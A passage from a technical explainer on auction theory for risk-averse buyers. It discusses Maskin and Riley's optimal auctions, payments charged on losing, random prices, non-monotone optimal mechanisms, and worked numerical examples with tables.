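(1/r) [x ln z + (1 − x) ln y + H(x)],

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of the win-or-lose lottery. Its derivative with respect to x is b − a. When winners pay more than losers, the seller gains by selling more often, and when losers pay more, by selling less often. Revenue is greatest when the two payments are equal, at

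x = z/(z + y),

with a fee of (1/r) ln(z + y), win or lose.

An argument without calculus gives the same result and also covers random payments. The sum z + y is the average of exp(r × payment) over winning and losing. For a given value of that average, the mean payment is largest when the payment does not vary, because the exponential curves upwards. A buyer to whom the good was worthless would care only about z + y, so a risk-neutral seller would collect the most from such a buyer by charging a fixed amount, whether the buyer wins or loses.

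As value rises, z rises and y falls, so z/(z + y) rises. The best chance of winning is therefore monotone, even though incentive compatibility does not require it to be. In the two-offer menu, the seller should replace B with a 0.573 chance of the good for a fee of 0.07, paid whether or not the buyer wins. This offer has the same z and y as B, so every buyer finds it equally attractive, but the seller gains 0.07 instead of losing 0.146.

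With a single buyer who has constant absolute risk aversion, this argument works for any distribution of values. For risk-averse utility in general, Maskin and Riley require that the density of values not decline too fast, and warn that otherwise the optimal chance of winning may fall as value rises over some range.

### The best menu for two types

A small example shows what the optimum looks like. Let r = 1, and let the buyer's value be ln 2 (about 0.693) or ln 4 (about 1.386) with equal probability, so that k is 1/2 or 1/4. With a plain price, the seller earns 0.693 on average, whether she charges ln 2 and sells to both types or charges ln 4 and sells only to the high type.

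Write z and y for the offer meant for the low-value buyer. The seller pushes that buyer to the point of indifference about taking part, so z/2 + y = 1. The high-value buyer must do as well as by taking the same offer, which makes k z + y equal to z/4 + y. The most lucrative way to provide that utility is to sell the good for certain at a fee of ln(z + 4y). Average revenue is then

½ ln(z + y) + ½ ln(z + 4y).

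Substituting y = 1 − z/2 makes the seller's expected revenue ½ ln[(1 + z/2)(4 − z)], which is largest at z = 1, where y = 1/2. The low-value buyer gets a 2/3 chance of the good for a fee of ln 1.5, about 0.405, payable win or lose. The high-value buyer gets the good for certain at ln 3, about 1.099. The seller earns 0.752 on average, about 8.5 per cent more than the best plain price would earn.

This resembles Matthews's solution as Miller and colleagues summarise it, in which a buyer who pays more up front gets a greater chance of the object. Their own proposal charges losers nothing. The seller names a price and, if the buyer refuses it, sometimes leaves and sometimes offers a lower one. In this example the best such scheme starts at a price of about 1.06. After a refusal the seller leaves with probability 0.44 and otherwise offers the good at 0.693. The scheme earns 0.723, so it keeps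 roughly half of the gain over a single price without charging losers.

### Several buyers

With several buyers, the seller can no longer choose each type's x separately, because selling more often to one type means selling less often to another. The optimum is still monotone if the buyers are identical, meaning they share one distribution of values and one degree of risk aversion. The proof works by sorting the chances of winning.

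Hold z and y fixed again and write revenue from a type as

(1/r) [ln y + x ln(z/y) + H(x)].

Suppose that x falls somewhere as value rises, and that we reassign the same chances so that they increase with value. The first term does not change, because it does not involve x, and neither does the average of H(x), because the same chances occur equally often. The middle term rises on average, because ln(z/y) increases with value and the larger chances now go with its larger values. Buyers' incentives do not change, because they depend only on z and y, which stay fixed.

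Offers A and B show the size of the effect. If half the buyers have the low value and half have the high value, the original menu loses 0.073 per buyer. The loss falls to 0.036 if the low-value buyers get the 1/4 chance and the high-value buyers get the 1/2 chance, with payments that preserve z and y.

A seller with a single good must also be able to deliver the sorted chances. The winner can come from a given group of types only if at least one buyer belongs to that group. If each of n buyers belongs to it with probability q, the winner comes from the group with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. This limit depends on how large the group is, not on which types are in it. The types with the largest chances met the limit before sorting, and sorting gives those chances to the highest-value types, so they meet it too. Maskin and Riley prove that if a rising allocation rule meets the limit for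 every group of highest-value types, some auction produces that rule.

Sorting does not raise revenue over a range of values where z and y are constant. Because H is concave, the seller earns more by giving every type in that range the average chance of winning. Every optimal auction for identical buyers is therefore monotone, apart from types that occur with probability zero.

Competition changes the fees. If rivals keep a type's chance of winning below z/(z + y), the formulas for b and a imply that the type pays more on winning than on losing. Maskin and Riley's first-order conditions give the same result. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a buyer pays the same on winning as on losing, unless competition or the limit of 1 on the chance of winning holds x down, in which case the buyer pays more on winning.

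Maskin and Riley credit Matthews with proving that, under constant absolute risk aversion, the seller fully insures the buyer with the highest possible value. That buyer is equally well off winning or losing, so the difference between the two payments equals the buyer's value. Adding risk to this buyer's offer would deter nobody, since no buyer has a higher value and might be tempted to take it. Matthews also showed that the result can fail with a single buyer. In the two-type example, the high-value buyer gets the good for certain, so there is no risk of losing to insure against.

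### Exponential utility with the opposite curve

The buyer's value factors out whether utility is concave or convex. Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents*, solve the case of buyers who enjoy gambling, with utility β(exp(α w) − 1). A seller facing risk-averse buyers wants payments to be as steady as possible, while one facing risk-loving buyers wants them as spread out as possible. Nikolova and colleagues cap payments because the seller could otherwise earn unlimited revenue by charging an enormous sum with a tiny probability.

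For one buyer, the optimal mechanism of Nikolova and colleagues is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price set at random to either zero or the maximum. Suppose the value is uniform on [0,1] and α = 1. The risk-neutral optimum is a price of 1/2. If the seller instead offers an even chance of paying 0 or 1, the average price is the same, but buyers accept whenever their value is above about 0.38, and revenue rises from 0.25 to 0.31. For several identical buyers and a high enough maximum price, the optimal mechanism gives the good to the highest-value buyer for free and charges losers the maximum with some probability. Both mechanisms are monotone. Nikolova and colleagues show that these optimality results do not carry over to convex utility functions other than the exponential.

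### Value inside or outside the curve

Under constant absolute risk aversion, x need not rise with v because the good is treated as equivalent to a sum of money, so that v and b enter the same curved function. *Optimal Selling With Risk-Averse Agents* (Siedner, 2020) uses a different model, in which the buyer's utility is a fixed amount θ for having the good plus a concave function of money, so a given payment lowers every type's utility by the same amount. If the seller measures payments in lost utility instead of money, the buyer is risk neutral. For example, a buyer with exponential utility who pays s loses exp(α s) − 1. Myerson's argument then applies to x itself, so the chance of winning must rise with θ whatever losers pay or receive.

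The two models suit different goods. A dealer who buys a painting to resell it gains money, which makes further money less valuable to the dealer, who may therefore choose offer B. Siedner's model fits a collector whose enjoyment of the painting doesn't affect how much they value money. Such a collector will never accept a smaller chance of winning than one who has the same attitude to money but values the painting less.

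## What does the revenue-optimal auction for risk-averse buyers look like?

Constant absolute risk aversion is convenient because the buyer's value enters expected utility only through the multiplier exp(−r v). Maskin and Riley allowed utility to take many other shapes and asked which auction earns a risk-neutral seller the most. They found that, under certain conditions, a buyer's chance of winning rises with value. Unlike familiar auctions, the best auction charges some buyers for losing and compensates others.

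### Winning and losing in Maskin and Riley's model

In this model, a buyer who wins and pays t has utility u(−t, θ), and a buyer who loses and pays t has utility w(−t). The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how eager the buyer is for the good. Each buyer's θ is drawn independently from the same distribution F, with density f. In the leading case, θ is the buyer's value v and the good is equivalent to that sum of money, so a winner's utility is u(v − t) and a loser's is u(−t). The model also covers buyers who are unsure what the good will be worth.

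The routine assumptions are that buyers like money, dislike risk, and enjoy winning more if they are more eager. The argument relies most on the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth less to a more eager winner. If two winners have each paid 4, the one who values the good at 10 is in effect richer than the one who values it at 6, so money matters less to them.

Maskin and Riley add some milder restrictions: each further unit of eagerness adds no more utility than the last, a buyer for whom money matters less after winning than after losing is better off winning, and risk aversion does not rise too fast with eagerness. In the leading case, all the assumptions hold if marginal utility is a convex function of wealth, meaning that it falls at a slowing rate. This is true whenever absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth. The assumptions are harder to satisfy when owning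 the good makes money more enjoyable, because that raises an eager winner's marginal utility. In their example of this kind, utility on winning is (1 + θ)u(θ − t), and the assumptions hold if absolute risk aversion never increases with wealth and always exceeds 2.

### Three auctions for the same buyers

Selling insurance along with the good may not earn a seller more, even though a risk-averse buyer dislikes the risk of losing. To see why, suppose there are two buyers with values uniform on [0,1], whose utility is the square root of their surplus. In each of the following auctions the buyer with the higher value wins, so a buyer with value v wins with probability v.

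| Auction | Payment on winning | Payment on losing | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 2v/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Second-price | v/2 on average | 0 | 1/3 |
| Full insurance | v − v²/2 | −v²/2 | 1/3 |

In the full-insurance auction, a buyer with value v has a surplus of v²/2 if they win and receives v²/2 from the seller if they lose, so they bear no risk. Yet the seller earns no more than in the second-price auction, and a quarter less than in the first-price auction. A buyer with value 0.6 pays 0.42 if they win, only slightly more than the 0.40 paid in the first-price auction, and receives 0.18 if they lose.

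Maskin and Riley prove that the first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction whenever buyers are risk averse and both auctions have the same reserve price. Consider a first-price bidder who raises their bid slightly, to that of a buyer with a slightly higher value. This increases the chance of winning, which is worth u(v − b) each time it makes the difference, but reduces the surplus from every win. At the best bid the two effects balance, which requires

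b′(v) = [x′(v)/x(v)] × u(v − b)/u′(v − b).

In the second-price auction, the average payment on winning, B, follows the same equation with v − B in place of the last fraction. When utility is concave, u(s)/u′(s) is larger than s, because each earlier unit of surplus added more utility than the last one. Both b and B start at the reserve price, and b would rise faster wherever the two were equal, so b stays above B at every higher value. Since the first-price payment also does not depend on the losing bid, a risk-averse seller prefers the first-price auction too.

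Buyers and the seller may prefer different auctions. Matthews found that buyers whose absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth prefer the second-price auction to the first-price auction. The square-root buyers are an example, with expected utility of about 0.67 v^1.5 in the second-price auction and 0.58 v^1.5 in the first-price auction.

The full-insurance auction earns less because it also insures buyers who bid low. In a first-price auction, a buyer bids high partly out of fear of losing. If losing is no worse than winning, that fear disappears, and a small change in the bid matters only through its effect on the average payment. Maskin and Riley show that in the leading case, payments in the full-insurance auction do not depend on the shape of u. Revenue is therefore the same as with risk-neutral buyers, and by revenue equivalence it equals that of the second-price auction.

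The seller can thus use a buyer's risk aversion in two conflicting ways, by selling the buyer relief from risk and by using risk to deter low bids. The second-price and full-insurance auctions make too little use of risk as a deterrent. The first-price auction puts the most risk on the buyers with the highest values, whom the seller has the least reason to expose to it. In the example, the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing is v/3, which grows with the buyer's value.

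### When does risk aversion raise bids?

The argument about the first-price auction depends on which bid is riskier. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, call one bid safer than another if a buyer who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk averse. They show that a bid is safer when its best payoff is no higher than the other's and its worst payoff is no lower.

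Suppose a first-price bidder with value 0.6 is choosing between bids of 0.3 and 0.4. The higher bid yields a surplus of 0.2 if the highest rival bid is below 0.4. The lower bid yields 0.3 if the highest rival bid is below 0.3, but nothing if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the higher bid is safer. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that, when bidders know their own values, a more risk-averse population never bids less in a symmetric equilibrium, even if the values are correlated. Their proof compares equilibria in which bids rise with value and the lowest type bids the same amount.

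In a second-price auction whose bidders do not know exactly what the good is worth, risk aversion lowers bids instead. A higher bid matters only when it makes the bidder win rather than lose, and it then replaces a certain outcome with a risky one. For example, if the good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, a risk-neutral buyer would bid 1, but a buyer with constant absolute risk aversion of 1 would bid only 0.57. This does not contradict Maskin and Riley's ranking, which compares two auctions for the same buyers and also covers goods of uncertain quality, provided the buyers' private information is independent.

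### Why the best auction leaves buyers at risk

A truthful buyer's utility, V(v), grows with value at the rate x(v) m(v − b(v)), where m is marginal utility. In the general model, the rate is the chance of winning times the extra utility a winner would get from being slightly more eager. This local condition shows how the seller gains from exposing a buyer to risk.

If an auction fully insures a buyer with value v, the seller can gain by slightly lowering the price this buyer pays on winning and raising the payment on losing just enough to keep their expected utility unchanged. Money is equally valuable to a fully insured buyer in both outcomes, so the seller's loss from a small change is proportional to the square of the change. But the buyer now has more surplus on winning, and therefore a lower marginal utility. Honest utility then grows more slowly at v, so the seller can leave less utility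 to every buyer with a higher value. This gain is proportional to the change itself, so it exceeds the loss when the change is small.

The seller therefore makes money matter less to the buyer after winning than after losing, which in this model means the buyer is better off winning. Maskin and Riley prove that in the optimal auction, every type with a chance of winning is better off winning than losing, except the most eager type. With competing buyers, the seller insures the most eager type fully, as under constant absolute risk aversion.

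The gain from imposing risk disappears when the marginal utility of money does not depend on the buyer's eagerness. In Siedner's additive model, a buyer's utility from reporting honestly rises with eagerness at a rate equal to the chance of winning. Changing the price does not slow this growth, so the seller has no reason to add risk beyond the uncertainty over who gets the good. Maskin and Riley show that the best payments are then the same whether the buyer wins or loses.

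### From the local condition to an optimal auction

The local condition rules out small lies but not necessarily large ones. Maskin and Riley's partial converse closes this gap when the chance of winning and the price on winning never fall as value rises. To prove it, take a value v and a higher value v′. Adding up the local condition between them gives

V(v′) − V(v) = ∫ x(s) m(s − b(s)) ds ≥ x(v) ∫ m(s − b(v)) ds,

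where s runs from v to v′. The inequality holds because x(s) is at least x(v), and because the higher price b(s) leaves less surplus than b(v) would, and so a higher marginal utility. The right side is the amount by which the higher-value buyer would be better off than the lower-value buyer if both held the lower-value buyer's offer. So the higher-value buyer gets at least as much from the truth as from pretending to have value v. The same reasoning in the other direction rules out exaggeration.

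Maskin and Riley choose each type's chance of winning and two payments to maximise revenue, subject to the local condition, the participation constraint, and the limit on how often any group of high types can win a single good. They do not require the chance of winning or the price to rise with type. This is a control problem, like steering a moving system, except that the quantity being steered is honest utility, which changes across types instead of over time. If both the chance of winning and the price rise with type in the solution, no buyer gains from any lie, and the solution is an optimal auction.

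Monotonicity plays a different part here from the one it plays in Myerson's theory. Myerson could impose it from the start, since no incentive-compatible mechanism violates it. Maskin and Riley have to derive it from assumptions about preferences and the distribution of types. The assumption about the distribution is

2 + [f′(θ)/f(θ)²] K(θ) ≥ 0, where K(θ) = ∫ [w′(−a(θ))/w′(−a(s))] f(s) ds,

with s running from θ to 1, a(θ) the payment on losing, and w′ the marginal utility of money to a loser. K measures what the seller recovers by leaving less utility to everyone more eager than θ. Taking one unit of utility from type s brings in 1/w′(−a(s)) in money through the payment on losing, and K adds this up over all the higher types, scaled by what money is worth to a losing buyer of type θ.

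If utility is linear, w′ is always 1 and K is 1 − F(θ). The left side of the condition is then the slope of Myerson's virtual value, so the condition becomes his regular case. With risk-averse buyers, it still requires that the density not fall too fast. It holds for any density that never falls, including the uniform. For other distributions it is harder to check, because K depends on the losers' payments in the solution the seller is trying to find. Where the condition fails, the optimal chance of winning may fall as value rises over some range.

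### Are random prices worthwhile?

The mixed-price offer of Fu and colleagues, which charged either 1 or 3, kept an eager buyer honest by making the price uncertain. Maskin and Riley prove that, under their assumptions, the seller should never randomise the winner's price. Replacing a random price with its average makes the winner better off, because the winner is risk averse. It also makes honest utility grow more slowly with the buyer's value, because when marginal utility is convex, its average over several prices is at least its value at the average price. Both effects let the seller charge losers more.

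The theorem does not apply to capped utility because its marginal utility drops abruptly from 1 to 0 and so is not convex. Across values from 3 to 4, a buyer who wins at a price of either 1 or 3 has an average marginal utility of 0.4. If the buyer always paid the average price of 1.80 instead, that figure would be 0.8. The spread of prices therefore halves the average rate at which a winner's utility grows with value.

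Random prices can also raise revenue if eager buyers are much more averse to risk than reluctant ones. In an example of Maskin and Riley's, the reluctant buyer is risk neutral and the eager buyer has logarithmic utility. Suppose they value the good at 1 and 3 respectively. The seller offers a choice between a fixed price of 3 and a random price that is 0 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. The random price averages 1, so the reluctant buyer is willing to accept it. An eager buyer who had to pay 4 would have utility log(1 + 3 − 4), which is minus infinity, so they choose the fixed price. The seller collects each buyer's full value on average, which no menu with a fixed price for the reluctant buyer could do.

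### Who pays for losing

Under Maskin and Riley's assumptions, including the density condition, more eager buyers in the optimal auction have a higher chance of winning and pay more if they win. This holds among buyers with some chance of winning, until that chance reaches 1. The payment on losing follows a less obvious pattern.

A buyer barely eager enough to have a chance of winning must pay something when they lose. Such a buyer gains almost nothing from the auction overall and prefers winning to losing, so losing must leave them worse off than staying out. The seller can achieve this with, for example, a non-refundable entry fee. In the leading case with several buyers, the seller compensates the most eager buyers when they lose. The most eager type is equally well off whether it wins or loses, and it gains from taking part, so it must come out ahead even when it loses.

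Maskin and Riley prove that the average payment rises with a buyer's eagerness, even though the seller compensates eager buyers who lose. If the average payment fell over some interval of types, the seller could give every type in that interval the offer meant for its lowest type. More eager buyers would then get less utility, so the seller could charge them more.

In the leading case, if absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth, buyers never pay less when they win than when they lose, and they pay strictly more when they win if risk aversion decreases with wealth. Under the same condition, the seller turns away every buyer whose value is below some positive threshold, even though the good is worth nothing to the seller.

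### Selling to one buyer

The contrast with risk neutrality is sharpest with a single buyer. A seller facing one risk-neutral buyer earns the most by posting a price, so each type gets the good with probability 0 or 1. For a risk-averse buyer, under the same conditions as for the turning-away result, Maskin and Riley find three ranges of values. A buyer in the lowest range never gets the good, one in the highest always does, and one in the middle gets it with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

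The top range exists because nobody competes for the good. If even the highest type had only a chance of getting it, the seller would insure that type fully, charging a winner more than a loser by exactly the buyer's value. But whenever a winner pays more than a loser, the seller gains by selling more often, and would raise that type's chance of winning until the sale was certain.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer has constant absolute risk aversion with r = 5 and a value uniform on [0,1]. This buyer would swap an even chance of gaining 0 or 1 for about 0.14 in cash. The revenue-optimal menu charges each type a single fee, which the buyer pays whether or not they get the good.

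| Buyer's value | Chance of the good | Fee, win or lose |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| above 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |

The lower limit solves exp(5v) + 5v = 6 and the upper limit solves 5v − exp(−5v) = 4. The menu earns 0.277 on average, about 11 per cent more than the 0.25 from a posted price of 1/2. Buyers with values between 0.30 and 0.50, whom the posted price would exclude, have a chance of getting the good. Buyers with high values pay more than 1/2 because with the cheaper offers they would risk paying and getting nothing. Maskin and Riley point out that the chance of winning can also represent quality, measured as the probability that the product does not fall apart. A seller may then supply some buyers with a worse product even when perfect quality costs nothing extra.

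Siedner also finds a continuous range of lotteries in the additive model, but there the buyers who get the good for certain are exactly those who would buy it at the optimal price if they were risk neutral. For example, suppose the seller is risk neutral, and the buyer loses exp(s) − 1 in utility by paying s and gets utility θ from the good, where θ is uniform on [0,1]. By Siedner's formula, the buyer's chance of winning rises linearly from 0 at θ = 0.414 to 1 at θ = 0.5. This menu earns only about 0.25% more than the best single price. A posted price is therefore not optimal when the buyer is risk averse, but the seller's loss from using one depends heavily on the buyer's preferences. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2017) finds that a posted price is also not optimal for a single buyer whose dislike of risk does not come from the curvature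 of utility.

A seller who can charge only when the buyer gets the good has fewer selling schemes to choose from. *Strategy-proof Selling* (2024) studies this case for menus with a limited number of offers. The seller's problem has the same form as with a risk-neutral buyer, but the incentive constraints are no longer linear, so the best menu for a given distribution must be found by computation.

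Miller and colleagues work out when their scheme, in which the seller sometimes leaves after a refusal, beats a single price for a buyer with two possible values. The threat to leave loses the seller some sales to the low-value buyer but makes the high-value buyer accept a higher opening price. If the buyer is risk neutral, the lost revenue is always at least as large as the gain, so the seller should set a single price. A risk-averse buyer will pay more to avoid the same threat, so the gain can exceed the loss.

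Suppose the buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability and has constant absolute risk aversion of degree r. A seller who posts a single price of either 1 or 2 earns 1 on average, and one who could see the buyer's value would earn 1.50 on average.

| Risk aversion r | Opening price | Chance of leaving after a refusal | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 1.24 |
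| 20 | 1.85 | 0.05 | 1.40 |

The second price is 1 throughout. Miller and colleagues prove that as risk aversion grows without limit, a vanishingly small threat is enough to collect almost the buyer's full value. For a moderately risk-averse buyer, the method earns more than a single price only if neither value is too common. In this example with r = 1, the probability of the high value must be between 37 and 61 per cent. With r = 5, the range widens to between 3 and 83 per cent.

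## When is the revenue-optimal mechanism itself non-monotone?

The non-monotone auctions described so far, in which a higher-value buyer wins less often, all earn less than a fixed price would, so no seller would choose them. But in some sales the most profitable mechanism is itself non-monotone. The clearest cases arise when buyers with different values also have different attitudes to risk.

### A sale that skips the middle value

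The following example is our own calculation, not a published result, so we prove it in full. It starts from Maskin and Riley's lottery for a risk-neutral buyer with value 1 and a log-utility buyer with value 3, and adds a buyer whose value is between 1 and 3.

A seller faces a single buyer, whose value is 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and 3 with probability 5/8. A buyer with value 1 is risk neutral. A buyer with value 2 or 3 has utility ln(1 + w) from a surplus of w, as if they had savings of 1. Such a buyer would never accept any chance of a surplus of −1 or less, which would mean ruin. The value determines the attitude to risk, so the type is still a single number.

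The best mechanism treats the three values as follows.

| Value | Chance of winning | Price | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 with probability 3/4, 4 with probability 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A buyer with value 1 gets an average surplus of 0 from the random price, so they are willing to accept it. A buyer with value 2 or 3 would be ruined if the price were 4. The fixed price of 3 would ruin a buyer with value 2, and a buyer with value 1 would lose 2 by paying it. Everyone therefore reports truthfully. This does not depend on ties, since the seller can make buyers with values 1 and 3 strictly prefer their offers by discounting each offer slightly.

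The seller earns 1/4 × 1 + 5/8 × 3 = 2.125 on average. If all three types were risk neutral, the best mechanism would be a fixed price of 3, which earns 1.875. The extra 0.25 comes from the buyer with value 1, who pays their full value instead of going without.

### Why no other mechanism earns more

A risk-neutral buyer with value 1 never pays more on average than the good is worth to them, so this type contributes at most 1/4 to expected revenue. We still need to check whether the seller could earn more than 5/8 × 3 from the other two types by selling to a buyer with value 2.

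Suppose such a buyer gets the good with probability x, pays b on winning and pays a on losing. Either payment may be random. Paying a on losing costs the buyer at least a in utility, because ln(1 − a) is never more than −a. The participation constraint limits this cost to what the buyer gains from winning, x E[ln(3 − b)]. The seller's average revenue from value 2 is therefore at most

x E[b + ln(3 − b)].

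A buyer with value 3 could take the same offer. They would be just as well off as a buyer with value 2 after losing, and better off by ln(4 − b) − ln(3 − b) after winning. Since a buyer with value 2 gets at least zero, the seller must leave a buyer with value 3 a utility, or rent, of at least

x E[ln((4 − b)/(3 − b))].

Each unit of this rent costs the seller at least one unit of money. The cheapest way to give a buyer with value 3 a utility of U is to sell them the good for certain at a price of 4 − exp(U), which is at most 3 − U.

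The two bounds depend on b as follows, for each unit of x.

| Price on winning, b | Most the seller can earn from value 2 | Least rent for value 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 3.82 |
| 0.71 | 1.54 | 0.36 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.41 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.89 |
| 2.5 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 1.64 |

The ratio peaks at about 4.246, when b is about 0.71, so it never exceeds 4.25. Randomising the price cannot raise it above this limit, because the limit holds at every price. Value 3 is five times as common as value 2, so the rent always exceeds what the seller earns from value 2. Values 2 and 3 together contribute at most 15/8, and the seller's revenue is at most 2.125.

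The proof also shows that no monotone mechanism does equally well. Any positive x strictly lowers revenue, and the seller can reach 2.125 only by selling with certainty when the value is 1 or 3. Every optimal mechanism therefore has winning probabilities of 1, 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the seller offers a buyer with value 2 a 1/10 chance of the good at a price of 2. This adds 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025 to expected revenue. A buyer with value 3 would get a utility of 0.069 from that offer, so the seller must cut that buyer's price from 3 to about 2.928, which lowers expected revenue by 0.045.

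### Free deterrence at the bottom

The seller does not sell to a buyer with value 2 because stopping other buyers from imitating that buyer would reduce revenue, whereas stopping them from imitating a buyer with value 1 would not. A buyer with value 1 doesn't mind an uncertain price, so the seller can add enough risk to deter all other buyers without lowering the average payment. A buyer with value 2 dislikes risk as much as a buyer with value 3 does and has less surplus to absorb it, so any offer that a buyer with value 2 would accept is worth even more to a buyer with value 3.

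With finitely many possible values, a buyer's virtual value is their value minus a rent term (Yoon 2026, *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*). The rent term is the gap to the next higher value, multiplied by the probability of a higher value and divided by the probability of the buyer's own value. In the example, the virtual values are 1 − 3 = −2, 2 − 5 = −3 and 3. With linear utility, the seller doesn't sell to a buyer with value 1, because the rent left to higher types would exceed the revenue from the sale. The random price removes that rent, so the seller gains the full 1 from selling to this buyer.

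These virtual values dip at value 2, but the result does not depend on the dip. If the probabilities were 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4 instead, the virtual values would be −6, −4 and 3, which rise throughout, as in Myerson's regular case. The proof would still hold, because value 3 is six times as common as value 2 and the comparison does not involve the probability of value 1. The best mechanism again has chances of 1, 0 and 1, and earns 2.375.

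The example also works without the threat of ruin. Suppose buyers with values 2 and 3 have constant absolute risk aversion with r = 1, and values 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/4, 1/16 and 11/16. The seller can charge buyers with value 1 a price of 4.5 with probability 2/9 and nothing otherwise. The average price is 1, and a buyer with value 3 would get a utility of −0.035 from this offer. The ratio of revenue from value 2 to rent for value 3 now peaks at about 10.1, but value 3 is eleven times as common as value 2, so the seller again doesn't sell to buyers with value 2. The optimal mechanism was monotone when all buyers had the same constant degree of risk aversion, but here the degree is 0 for value 1 and 1 for the others.

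In both versions, risk aversion jumps as value rises from 1 to 2. Maskin and Riley exclude this by assuming that risk aversion does not rise too fast with eagerness.

### Why linear utility leads to ironing

When buyers share a single utility curve, no buyer type accepts risk without compensation. The distribution of values can still give the seller a reason to sell less often to a buyer with a higher value. When utility is linear, Myerson's ironing removes these dips in the probability of sale because incentive compatibility rules them out, and they would be unprofitable even if incentive compatibility allowed them.

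Suppose a buyer can understate their value but not overstate it. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, show that with quasi-linear utility and a continuous range of values, any allocation rule can then be made incentive compatible. The buyer's chance of winning can fall as their value rises, provided that their rent rises fast enough. The required rate depends on the rule's monotone envelope, which at each value is the highest chance of winning offered at that value or any lower one.

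Suppose a single buyer has linear utility and a value of 1, 2 or 3. The seller lets a buyer with value 1 win with probability x₁ and leaves them no rent, but lets a buyer with value 2 win with only a lower probability, x₂. A buyer with value 2 could get a rent of x₁ by reporting 1, and a buyer with value 3 could get 2x₁, so the seller must leave them at least these rents.

Suppose the seller now raises the chance for value 2 from x₂ to x₁ and charges 2(x₁ − x₂) more for it. A buyer with value 2 is no worse off. A buyer with value 3 who imitated value 2 would get at most the value-2 buyer's rent plus x₁. With rents at their minimum, this is 2x₁, which the value-3 buyer already gets. The seller therefore collects more from value-2 buyers without losing revenue from the others. Giving value 2 the lower chance saved no rent, because value 3's rent depended on the offer to value 1, not the offer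 to value 2.

Yoon proves that a seller earns no more when buyers can only understate their values than when they can lie in either direction. The result holds for any number of risk-neutral buyers with independent values and finitely many possible values each. The proof uses ironed virtual values to bound revenue from above.

### One utility curve for every buyer

Maskin and Riley warn that when their density condition fails, the optimal chance of winning may fall as a buyer's value rises. They say that one can show this, but give neither a proof nor an example. They contrast it with the risk-neutral case, in which the seller would keep the chance constant over some range of values.

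This can happen with a single buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3 and whose utility is ln(1 + w) in every case. Values 1 and 3 have probabilities close to 0.6 and 0.4, and value 2 is very rare. Apart from having three values instead of a continuum, this buyer's preferences satisfy Maskin and Riley's assumptions. The only difficulty is the steep drop in probability between values 1 and 2. As value 2 becomes rarer, the optimal menu approaches the following one, which comes from a numerical search.

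| Value | Chance of winning | Payment on winning | Payment on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.625 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.835 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.561 | none |

Ironing would give buyers with value 2 the same offer as buyers with value 1. The seller could do this here without leaving any extra rent, just as with linear utility, and would earn 0.369 on average from each buyer with value 2. The offer in the table earns 0.377, although it delivers the good less often.

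The gain comes from insurance. Under the offer meant for a buyer with value 1, a buyer with value 2 would have a surplus of 1.375 on winning and −0.195 on losing. Under their own offer, these become 1.165 and −0.103, and the buyer is willing to pay for the narrower gap. But insurance requires a higher price on winning, so the buyer has less surplus when they win and extra money matters more to them. Each win is then worth 0.380 more to a buyer with value 3 than to a buyer with value 2, up from 0.351. The seller must therefore reduce the chance of winning from 0.405 to 0.375 to keep the offer from becoming more attractive to a buyer with value 3.

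With constant absolute risk aversion, the same exercise would return the offer to value 1, so the seller would pool the two types as Myerson's ironing does. Separating them is worthwhile under logarithmic utility because absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

The dip is much smaller than in the first example, where the chance of winning dropped from 1 to 0. The extra revenue is also tiny, because the seller gains less than 0.01 from each buyer of a very rare type. Still, the example shows that a shared utility curve does not guarantee a monotone optimum, even with a single buyer and a form of risk aversion economists usually consider realistic.

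### Why adjacent comparisons are no longer enough

In the menu above, a buyer with value 3 is indifferent between all three offers, so the seller has to check whether this buyer would gain by reporting either 1 or 2. Mechanism designers often use the local approach, which checks only whether each type would imitate its nearest neighbours. It fails for this menu because it leaves out the report of 1.

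The seller has to check misreports between non-adjacent values as well as adjacent ones. Value 2 is so rare that the seller could give buyers with that value almost no chance of the good, plus a cash payment just large enough to stop them from reporting 1. A buyer with value 3 would then gain little from reporting 2, so if the seller checked only adjacent values, it would seem possible to raise that buyer's price from 2.561 to about 2.75. But at that price, the buyer would report 1 instead.

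Brett and Weymark (2017), in *Matthews–Moore Single- and Double-Crossing*, explain when the shortcut of checking only adjacent constraints is safe. Like kcb, they graph the utility of each offer against the buyer's type. If no two curves for the offers on a menu cross more than once or touch without crossing, a menu that satisfies the adjacent constraints satisfies all of them. A type could prefer a distant type's offer to its own, but not a neighbour's, only if two of the curves crossed at least twice.

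In the logarithmic menu, the curves for the offers to values 1 and 2 cross twice, at values of 2 and 3. The offer to value 2 is better than the offer to value 1 for buyers with values between 2 and 3, but worse for a buyer with value 1 or any value above 3. Under this utility function, the curves for two offers with fixed payments cross at most twice, because the difference between them changes direction at most once.

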